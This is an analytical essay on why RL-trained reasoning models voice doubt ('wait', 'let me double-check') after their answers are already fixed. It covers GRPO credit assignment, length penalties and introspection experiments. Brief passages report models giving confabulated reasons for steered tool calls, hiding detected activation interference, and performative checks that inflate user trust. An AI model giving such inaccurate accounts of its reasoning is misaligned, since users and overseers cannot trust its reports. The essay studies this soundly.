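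The result with wrong answers shows how a model could learn to check its work from examples in which checking failed. Further training with reinforcement learning can then reinforce the checks that succeed. During this stage, Llama checked and backtracked more but set fewer subgoals and worked backwards from the target less often.

Countdown is unusually well suited to learning to check answers, because a player can see at once whether an expression equals the target. Checks on competition problems are less reliable because they often reuse the original method. Later in training, Qwen also stopped voicing many of its checks and tried the next combination without writing that a result was "too high".

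### How an idle check earns credit

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each trace gets a reward, R. The training then computes an advantage for the trace:

advantage = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

A policy-gradient update raises the probability of every token in a trace when the trace's advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

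Suppose a model answers the train question four times and gets it right three times. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right trace an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. In a right trace, "Let me double-check" gets the same 0.58 as the line where the model worked out 17:15.

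This alone does not make idle checks more common. If all four traces contain one, the three pushes up and the one push down cancel out. But if only the right traces happen to contain one, training reinforces the check even though it did nothing.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, found signs of this in a run that started from Qwen3-4B-Base. Correct traces repeated their answer slightly more often than incorrect traces for the same question. During training, words for checking became more common both before and after the right answer first appeared in a trace. The increase before the answer may reflect useful checking, but the increase after it is harder to explain that way.

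Liu and colleagues identified another reason why traces grow. GRPO divides the training signal for a trace by its length, so each token in a wrong trace of 200 tokens gets half the penalty it would get in one of 100 tokens. Training therefore favours longer traces when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is right. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting longer, so a growing trace is poor evidence that a model is learning to reflect.

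Reinforcement learning can also remove the habit. *Inherited, Not Invented* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it wrote none in three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many of the early traces had hit a length limit and received no reward, which may have contributed to the word's disappearance, but it also disappeared when the limit was much higher. Rewarding the trace as a whole therefore allows words that serve no purpose to survive, but does not guarantee that they will.

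### Charging for length

A length penalty changes which checks are worth making. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, charge only for the text after the final answer first appears. If the answer is right,

reward = 1 − β × number of tokens after the final answer first appears

and if it is wrong, the reward is 0. The number β sets the price of a token. For their smaller model they used 0.0002, so a 200-token check that confirms a right answer costs 0.04.

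Take the invented model from earlier that gets 900 of 1,000 first answers right. Its check keeps 895 of them, breaks 5 and repairs 20 wrong ones. The repairs cost nothing, because there the final answer appears only at the end of the check. With a 200-token check, the average reward is (895 × 0.96 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.879. The table compares this with other cases, including an idle check that never changes an answer:

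| | No charge | Charge, 50-token check | Charge, 200-token check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Idle check | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.864 |
| Useful check | 0.915 | 0.906 | 0.879 |

Without a length penalty, the idle check doesn't reduce the model's reward. The penalty makes skipping that check more rewarding, but it also means that a useful check raises the reward only if it is shorter than about 84 tokens. The model would therefore learn to drop the 200-token check, even though it repairs a fifth of the errors. Penalizing the length of the whole trace would also discourage the working that produces the answer.

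The size of the penalty β matters less than one might expect when every answer in a group is right. Suppose two correct traces have 0 and 200 tokens after the answer. At β = 0.0002, their rewards are 1 and 0.96, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. Halving β changes the rewards to 1 and 0.98, but the advantages stay the same. Even a tiny penalty therefore strongly discourages checking on questions the model always gets right. Chang and colleagues avoided this by using a variant of GRPO that skips such questions.

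### Training against idle checks

With this penalty, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters generated 52.8% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 44.7% to 52.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model generated 56.7% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 55.2% to 61.6%.

Much of the gain probably came from finishing within the token limit. Chang and colleagues cut every response off at 8,192 tokens, and the original small model failed to finish its reasoning in 351 of 480 attempts at AIME 2024. On MATH-500, where that model seldom hit the limit, accuracy went from 85.1% to 84.7% while the length halved. The MATH-500 result is better evidence that most of the lost text had not helped the model reach the answer.

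Penalizing the text after the answer was not clearly better than a well-designed penalty on overall length. DLER, a rival model trained with an overall length penalty, reached 54.9% with nearly the same reduction in length, although a larger share of its reasoning still came after the answer.

Wei and colleagues edited the traces instead. During training, they cut a trace shortly after the right answer had appeared, had the model write up its answer from there, and scored the shortened version above the original. They also protected the shared opening from any punishment meant for the longer version. The table gives average reasoning tokens and accuracy over three years of AIME, GPQA-Diamond and a coding test:

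| Further training | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,407; 71.8% | 13,609; 63.6% | 14,572; 80.8% |
| GRPO | 16,739; 71.5% | 13,365; 63.2% | 13,238; 78.7% |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 17,051; 70.5% | 13,030; 62.6% | 13,710; 79.1% |
| GRPO with edited traces | 12,545; 72.3% | 10,572; 63.9% | 10,979; 79.8% |

Editing shortened the reasoning by about a quarter, and accuracy changed by a point or less. The method has a built-in advantage because it removes only text that follows a correct answer, where further checking can't improve the answer but could make it wrong. The length penalty barely shortened the traces, so it doesn't represent length penalties in general well.

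Other training methods can also raise or lower the amount of doubt a model voices. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) removed repeated self-checks from training traces, and the model then wrote "wait" and "check" less often. In *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), a method that penalises flawed reasoning raised the number of reflection words in Qwen3-4B's responses from 3.6 to 7.5, while two other methods lowered it to 2.2 and 0.8.

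### Checking as insurance

If a model voices doubt to guard against mistakes, it should do so more often after an error. *Inherited, Not Invented* tested this by planting an arithmetic error in a series of correct steps and letting OLMo-3 continue. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared within two sentences in 47.1% of cases with an error and 19.9% of cases without one. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word had become a better sign of an error, though the model also wrote it more often when there was none.

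When errors are rare, most expressions of doubt can follow correct reasoning, even if the model voices doubt much more often after a mistake. Suppose one stretch of reasoning in 20 contains an error. At the later rates, only about 13% of the "waits" would follow an error, so most of the doubt would seem to serve no purpose.

It is less clear whether training makes real changes of direction more common. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used GPT-4o to identify such changes and found no increase over hundreds of checkpoints. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, people labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3, and by their labels the share containing a revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one language model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. The human sample is small, but the disagreement is a reason to distrust trends measured by a single automated judge.

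Zhou, Ling and colleagues found that checks can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, saw the same thing while training Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, and calls these cases "Oops Moments".

A model that could tell when it was wrong would need fewer checks. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The models became much better at this and then solved problems with far fewer tokens.

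### A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, had three reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then measured how far these guesses were from the answer the model reached by reasoning. The tasks were counting letters, logic puzzles and AIME problems. Responses were 21% to 43% longer in the half of the questions where the guesses were further off than in the other half. On the logic puzzles, for example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,214 tokens in the half with the further-off guesses and 2,966 in the other.

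Harder questions could produce the same pattern. But within a task, the models took about as long to reach a first answer however far off the guesses were, so the extra text came after that answer. The AIME figures are less convincing because the guesses there were almost always wrong, so their distance from the answer partly reflects how unusual a number the answer is.

Two experiments tested whether the guess causes the extra reasoning. In one, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a distilled 14-billion-parameter model reached an answer. This shortened the text after that point by 31% to 54%, while accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting and rose on the other tasks. The model's attention to the question was also over four times as high when it voiced doubt as it was elsewhere, which suggests that rereading the question brings back the guess.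 However, a model that can't see the question also can't check its answer against it, so less checking would be expected here whatever causes it.

The other experiment is stronger because it changed the guess itself. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on false statements about letter counts that it had tended to guess correctly. Its responses then averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on false statements about other words. Training on correct statements about counts it had guessed badly shortened its responses, which averaged 412 tokens compared with 601. A wrong first guess can therefore cause extra reasoning, at least in this model when it counts letters.

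Conflict between a model's guess and its reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The models also voiced some doubt when the two agreed, and so did the models in Boppana and colleagues' high-confidence traces. Methods that shorten reasoning don't remove the conflict. Dang and colleagues tried four on letter counting, and all four shortened the responses, but responses with worse guesses were still 27% to 46% longer than the rest, compared with 32% before.

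### Telling the explanations apart

Base models already voice doubt, and those that don't write "wait" rarely acquire the word from reinforcement learning alone. The evidence therefore counts most clearly against the idea that reinforcement learning creates the habit. Training can make an inherited habit more or less common, depending on the details. The released version of OLMo-3 writes "wait" far more often than its base model does, but when *Inherited, Not Invented* trained the same base with a different recipe, the word became slightly rarer.

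Imitation alone does not fully explain the habit either. A model that only copied the style of its training data would not be expected to write "wait" three times as often after a planted error, or to reason for longer after learning a false letter count. Training examples can still teach a model the words and, to some extent, when to use them. Training on traces full of checks may also be worthwhile because, as Kang and colleagues found, it improves first answers.

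Insurance and leftover credit are harder to tell apart, because a check that repairs one answer in a thousand looks almost the same as one that repairs none. A small penalty for checking during training could help separate them. The model should still make short checks that repair errors on problems where its first answers are often wrong, but it should stop making checks that repair nothing on any problem.

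## What the mismatch shows about a model's picture of its own reasoning

A reader may take "let me double-check" as a sign that a model has a self-model, a representation of itself that, in this case, covers how far its reasoning has got and what it still has to do. Knowing how the model learned the phrase doesn't settle what it reveals about the model. Performative reconsideration seems to undercut the reader's inference, but how much depends on what the phrase means.

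### What "let me double-check" could mean

In the train example, the model reaches 17:15, writes "Let me double-check" and redoes the sum. The phrase could mean that the model is unsure of 17:15, which is false if the model is sure. It could also mean only that a check comes next, which is true because the model does redo the sum, even though the answer never changes.

The model may also be giving itself an instruction. *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking* (2025) divides a trace into reasoning statements, in which the model works on the task, and control statements, in which it assesses and regulates its reasoning. Switches between the two often occur at words like "wait" and "hmm". An instruction can't be false, but it fails if the model doesn't follow it or would have made the same check anyway.

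The simplest possibility is that the phrase is a learned habit and not an assertion. This would be wrong if the model used the phrase more often when its answer was not yet fixed, and the preceding text alone didn't explain the difference.

Each of these has some support. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" almost three times as often after a planted error, as one would expect if the word were a report of uncertainty. Muennighoff and colleagues' model did better when they added "Wait" than when they forced it to continue with no added word, so the word can work as an instruction. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B picked up "wait" by imitation and then lost it while its accuracy rose, which looks more like habit. A single "wait" can be several of these at once.

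A report of uncertainty can also be true when the answer is fixed, because doubting that an answer is right is different from being likely to change it. Suppose a model gives the same answer to a hard chemistry question in 99 of 100 continuations but rates its chance of being right at 80%. It may keep giving that answer because it has no better method to try. "I'm not sure about this" would then be accurate, even if a probe predicted the model's answer with 99% confidence. This matters less for Boppana and colleagues' easy exam questions, where the probes were well calibrated, so answers predicted with high confidence were usually right and there was little reason for doubt.

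### The argument from mismatch

The case against reading a self-model into these remarks can be set out as follows:

1. A model that represents itself as directing its reasoning would track whether its answer is settled.
2. The model's words of doubt do not track whether its answer is settled.
3. So its words of doubt are no evidence that it represents itself as directing its reasoning.

The mismatch removes one reason to believe that the model has a self-model, but it isn't evidence against one. To conclude that the model has no self-model, we would also have to assume that whatever it tracked would show in its words.

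Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. A researcher starts by giving a 30% chance that a model has a self-model of this kind, then sees it voice doubt about an answer that was already settled. If models do this in 40% of traces whether or not they have a self-model, the chance stays at 30%. If a self-model would halve the rate to 20%, the chance becomes

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 18%

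So the mismatch counts against a self-model only to the extent that a self-model would have prevented it.

### Whether a self-directing model would track being settled

The first premise may not hold, because a model could direct its reasoning and still voice the same doubt about settled and unsettled answers. For example, it could follow a rule of checking every answer once, as a careful person might reread every email before sending it. The premise is appealing because directing one's reasoning includes deciding when to stop, which is hard to do well without some idea of whether the answer is settled.

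It is also hard for a model to track whether its answer is settled, because that depends on what it would write across many continuations, and it writes only one. Experimenters need around a hundred restarts to estimate this. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents that reasoned before acting switched their preferred action 6.0 times on average before settling on one, and an agent has no obvious way to tell whether its latest switch is the last.

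It is therefore more reasonable to expect a rough estimate. A self-directing model should voice doubt less often when its answer is settled, but it needn't stop altogether.

### Whether the words track it

By this weaker standard, the second premise is too strong. On Boppana and colleagues' easy exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about 45% as often per step in traces where the probe was confident throughout as in other traces. If a step is equally likely to come from either kind of trace, finding a reconsideration in it lowers the chance that it came from a confident trace from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 1) = 31%. The model's words therefore give a little information about its state. They are less informative about single steps, where backtracking had no consistent link to nearby shifts in the probe's reading.

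Other wording may track commitment better than words of doubt do. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the agents usually settled on an action around the middle of the trace. The share of sentences describing the agent's surroundings fell from 68% before that point to 29% after it, and direction words used as explicit answers rose from 29 occurrences to 1,751. This change doesn't require the agent to represent that it has settled, because a trace that follows the standard order of describing a situation and then choosing would show much the same change.

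Some of the apparent mismatch may also arise because researchers judge the answer to be fixed earlier than it is, a risk that Dalton's addition results illustrate. If the answer is still open when a model writes "wait", the model is describing its reasoning accurately, and the researcher was wrong to label the answer as fixed.

Doubt that tracks uncertainty is partial evidence that a model has a self-model, but a simple reflex could also produce it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate without representing the activations as its own. A model could likewise have learned to write "wait" whenever its next-token probabilities are spread out. Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order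 representation, which is a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

### Self-models that are wrong

Even if the mismatch were complete, the model could still have a self-model, though an inaccurate one. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that a person's sense of self comes from a conscious representation of the whole organism, which he calls the phenomenal self-model. He calls it "transparent" because the person does not experience it as a representation. They experience themselves as, say, choosing where to direct their attention.

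In *The myth of cognitive agency*, Metzinger (2013) applies the theory to thinking. One layer of the self-model, the epistemic agent model, represents a person as someone who controls, or could control, what they come to know. He argues that this representation collapses when the mind wanders, and that controlled thought is the exception. By his rough figures, healthy adults are conscious for about 20 hours a day, including dreams, but control their thinking for only 9.6 hours, so they lack control for a little over half of their conscious life. He calls this estimate conservative and puts the true share at about two thirds.

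Metzinger also allows for "hallucinating" epistemic agency, in which a person's self-model wrongly represents them as directing their thoughts. A meditator may report, "I have just realized that I was daydreaming and redirected my attention", but the shift may have happened automatically and been represented as the meditator's own act only afterwards. A reasoning model that wrote "let me double-check" after its answer was fixed could similarly be representing itself as still deciding.

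This reply shows that the stronger conclusion doesn't follow, but it isn't evidence that any model has a self-model. Metzinger's theory concerns conscious experience, so only its functional part applies to reasoning models without further argument. The claim that a model has a self-model could also become untestable. If accurate statements about its reasoning support the claim and inaccurate ones are compatible with it, nothing the model says can count against it. An inaccurate self-model has to be detectable in some other way, most plausibly through its effects on what the model does next.

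Metzinger's account suggests one such effect. He argues that mental autonomy depends on having a veto, the ability to suspend or end an ongoing mental process, and on knowing that one has it. For a reasoning model, the equivalent would be the ability to abandon an announced check once it becomes pointless. The models in earlier sections mostly finished their confirmatory checks, but researchers gave them little reason to stop early.

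### Self-models that stay silent

A model could also have an accurate self-model that never shows up in the text it writes. Even people don't need words to represent themselves. Vance (2018), in a commentary on *The myth of cognitive agency*, argues that much of the story people construct about themselves is wordless and takes place in dreams.

Training could also keep a reasoning model's self-model out of its text, since rewarding correct answers doesn't reward the model for writing that it has already settled on one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, discussed below, gives an example of training that keeps a model from reporting what it detects. Gemma3-27B could sometimes detect that researchers had interfered with its activations, but it reported this in only 10.8% of cases. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations linked to refusing requests, the figure rose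 to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

There are a few candidates for an internal representation of progress that the model doesn't voice. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to identify which tenth of a trace a model had reached. The probes worked on traces like those they were trained on, but much less well on longer ones. According to the paper, they may partly have detected the token's position or the expected length of the trace. The confidence direction that Cheng and colleagues found is a better candidate, because pushing along it changed how many further answers the model proposed. But confidence that an answer is right is a judgement about the answer, and a model could have it without representing anything about its own reasoning.

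### The view that traces are not thought

A more radical response is that nobody should have read the trace as a self-report. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking" misleads users and researchers. They accept that the text helps the model reach correct answers but deny that its meaning to a human reader explains how.

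Their best evidence comes from small models that they trained to find paths through mazes. The training data included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so they could check whether each trace was valid. A trace's validity was only loosely related to whether the path was right. They then trained models on traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace belonged to the wrong problem. Accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, but it dipped when they mixed the two. A consistent pattern in the training data seemed to matter more than what the traces meant.

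These results show that a trace can be useful without being meaningful. This is less clear for large models writing English, which learned what the words mean, or at least how people use them, long before any training on traces. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and argues that people shouldn't rely on traces for safety monitoring until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the traces correspond to internal computation.

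Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that DeepSeek-R1's "aha moment" is unlike a person's. A person says "aha" because their internal state has suddenly changed, but they say a language model has no such state, and that writing "aha" only adds one more token to its context. This goes too far, because a model's activations can change sharply at a particular step, even though anyone with the text and the weights could recompute them. They did so when DeepSeek-R1 turned to Python 3 and the probe's prediction changed with its written answer. Researchers can measure whether a particular "aha" comes with such a change.

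If Kambhampati and colleagues are right, the argument from mismatch reaches a true conclusion for the wrong reason. Words of doubt aren't evidence that a model has a self-model, because they were never reports, and for the same reason a mismatch isn't evidence that it lacks one. Their position only partly explains why "wait" is much more common after a planted error. They accept that parts of a trace may make sense to a reader by accident, but object to relying on this.

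They have practical grounds for that objection. In a user study they describe, people who saw a trace or a summary of it trusted the model's answer more, whether or not it was right. A performative check could have the same effect, since it gives readers the impression that the model has tested its answer.

### What people fail to notice about themselves

A mismatch between words and process is not enough to rule out a self-model, because people have self-models and show the same mismatch. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour. Some participants were unaware of a stimulus that had influenced their response, others were unaware that they had responded, and others knew of both but not that one had affected the other. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their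 higher mental processes. That conclusion remained contested, and Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, takes the dispute as typical of how polarised views on introspection had become.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed participants pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials they secretly presented the rejected face as the one the participant had chosen. Participants often failed to notice and explained why they had preferred it. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations matched those for real choices in emotion, detail and confidence. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present this effect, called choice blindness, as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research.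 The participants' explanations resemble the made-up reasons that steered models generated for a tool call they would not otherwise have made.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers explains such errors by denying that people observe their own thoughts directly. On his view, as Singh and colleagues summarise it, people infer their own mental states in the same way they infer other people's. Someone who hears themselves say "let me check" can conclude that they are unsure. We should then expect errors, and they don't mean that people lack self-knowledge.

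A reasoning model could have self-knowledge of this kind fairly easily, because everything it writes becomes input to its later steps. After writing "Let me double-check", it can process the phrase as if someone else had written it and continue as an unsure writer would. Its picture of its own reasoning would then come partly from the words it wrote. Singh and colleagues point out that this inferential kind of self-knowledge is easier to achieve, and that it isn't what people usually mean when they say models can introspect.

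The comparison with people works as an objection to the stronger conclusion, but it doesn't support the hypothesis that language models have self-models. We have other evidence that people have them. A person who wrongly explains why they chose a face can still notice that they are tired, put off a decision or stop a train of thought. A language model's words are often the main evidence that it has a self-model, so discrediting them weakens the hypothesis much more.

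Choice-blindness experiments also test a different kind of statement, because participants explain a past choice after someone has deceived them about it. A model writes "Let me double-check" partway through its reasoning, and in an ordinary trace nobody has interfered. People might be much better at saying that they are still deciding than at saying why they decided.

Finally, people usually learn to say "I'm not sure" while they themselves are sure of some things and unsure of others. A language model first learns the phrase from text written by people, whose uncertainty had nothing to do with the model's activations. Later training on the model's own answers may connect the phrase to its own state, but nothing guarantees this.

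### Direct tests of self-report

Researchers can put a known state inside a model and ask the model about it, which they can't do with people. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He took a steering direction from a prompt in capital letters and injected it into a model's activations in a new conversation. He had told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

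Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. They reported it immediately, before they had written anything that could have revealed it to them. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four criteria, and they are useful for judging "let me double-check":

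- Accuracy: the report is true of the model's internal state.
- Grounding: the report would change if the state changed.
- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the state as its own state before reporting it, instead of just turning the state into words.

If a model's expression of doubt is a report on its own reasoning, the report is inaccurate in performative reconsideration, because the answer is already fixed. Even an accurate report may not meet the internality criterion, which requires that the model not infer its state from its own output. By step 6 of the train example, the trace already contains a complete derivation of 17:15, so a model could judge from the text alone whether anything was left to check. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence on metacognitive representation.

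Another of Lindsey's experiments is a rough counterpart to choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked whether it had meant to write it. By default, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that word, it accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have used its earlier activations to decide whether the output was its own. This is closer to a self-model than detecting an injection, because the model was asked about its own part in what happened. Lindsey stresses that all these abilities are highly unreliable.

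Later studies show that the detection is real but differ on what kind of ability it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced it in open models to a two-stage circuit. One set of features responds to injected vectors and suppresses a second set, which otherwise makes the model answer "no". The base version of Gemma3-27B lacked the ability, since it reported an injection about as often in trials without one (42.3%) as in trials with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

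*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that open models can often tell that something is wrong without being able to say what. The models tend to name a common, concrete concept instead of the one that had been injected. A "wait" in a reasoning trace might similarly signal that something is irregular, but not what it is or whether the answer might be wrong.

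Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect interference with their activations or merely notice that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often called this an injected thought. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, which may do better.

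*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports more favourable evidence. It changed only the models' hidden states, varying where in the text the change occurred while keeping the visible text the same, and the models' reports changed accordingly. The paper takes this to support a functional kind of metacognition, though its evidence for a representation of the state itself is again indirect. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), finds mixed evidence that models have special access to their own states. In one study it covers, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same behavioural data did. In another, models' judgements of grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

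### Training models to report their states

Models that don't reliably report their states may be able to learn to. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning taught a model to base its reports on signals that correlated with the state rather than on the state itself. When they altered the internal value during training and trained the model to report the altered value, its reports became more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data. A model trained to say whether its answer is settled could have the same problem. It might learn that answers are usually unsettled in long traces about hard problems, and report on that basis without using its own state. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) makes the broader point that accurate reports alone often can't establish introspection.

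In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer checkable questions about their own computation. Many modern models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Geiping asked, for example, which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a given word. The correct answers came from the same run in which the model's response was scored, because answers collected earlier in training would have described a slightly different model. The models learned most of the question types and could answer them in ordinary conversation.

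One type of question comes close to the subject here. It was about the earliest layer at which the model's prediction of the next token became final. That prediction settles while the model processes a single token, whereas an answer in a reasoning trace settles over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

Geiping also tested whether the model's reports followed its internal state when the text stayed the same. Tiny rounding differences sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts a model uses. The trained model could name the two candidates but could only guess which one it had used. So when the difference is very small, even a model trained to report its routing may rely mostly on what can be predicted from the text.

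### An experiment on being settled

None of these studies tests whether a model represents its answer as settled and uses that representation to decide whether to keep checking. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) is the closest precedent for such a test. The researchers measured models' confidence on 1,000 four-option factual questions, then asked the questions again with the option to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. Steering Gemma 3 27B towards higher confidence made it abstain less, and steering it the other way made it abstain more. The models answered directly, without a long reasoning trace, but the same design could be applied to a model's decision to keep checking.

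An experimenter would stop a reasoning model each time it first states an answer, before it voices any doubt. From that point, the experimenter would measure how often the model starts a check when it continues freely, and how settled the answer is. An answer's settledness is the share of 100 continuations that keep it when every continuation has to begin with a check. Without the forced check, an answer could look settled merely because the model hadn't checked it. With 100 continuations, the measured share would usually fall within about six percentage points of a true share of 90%. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) offers a measure that takes less computation, which tracks the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of answers and finds when its preference becomes stable.

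The next step is to separate whether an answer is settled from how confident the model is in it. The experimenter would ask a copy of the model to rate its confidence, then pair stopping points that have equal ratings and similar positions in the trace but differ in whether the answer is settled or open. The experimenter would then train a probe to distinguish the two from the activations. The probe should beat both a classifier that sees only the text and a second model that reads the same trace. Averaging the activation differences within pairs also gives a "settled" direction for steering.

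The experimenter would then push the activations along this direction at the last token of the stated answer, stop steering, and let the model continue. The text up to that point would be identical with and without the push. Different explanations of voiced doubt predict different results:

| What controls checking | Can the probe detect "settled"? | Checks at paired points | Effect of pushing towards "settled" | Effect of pushing towards "confident" |
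|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned habit | No | Equally common | None | None |
| Confidence in the answer | No | Equally common | None | Fewer checks |
| Habit, with an unused representation of being settled | Yes | Equally common | None | None |
| A representation of being settled | Yes | More common when open | Fewer checks | Little or none |

If a model's representation of being settled controls whether it checks its work, strengthening that representation should sometimes make the model skip a check that would have caught an error. The model would then be acting on a false picture of its own reasoning, which Metzinger's account allows for, and an experimenter could measure the effect. Adding a random vector of the same length should not have this effect, and strengthening the representation should leave the model's forced answer and confidence rating unchanged.

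Steering can show that a representation can control checking without showing that it normally does, as Cheng and colleagues warned about confidence. To test whether it does, the experimenter could make an answer more settled by ordinary means, such as adding a second correct derivation to the trace. If this lowers the rate of checking from 60% to 30%, the experimenter then repeats the run while holding activations along the "settled" direction at their earlier level. If checking now falls only to 54%, then 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the effect, depended on that representation.

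A fixed reflex could still pass all of these tests. Kumaran and colleagues' final experiment suggests how to make that less likely. They told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold. Researchers could similarly tell a reasoning model to check its answer only if the chance of changing it is above 10% in some runs, and above 30% in others. When that chance is 20%, the model should check under the first instruction and stop under the second, whereas a reflex with a built-in threshold would do the same thing both times.
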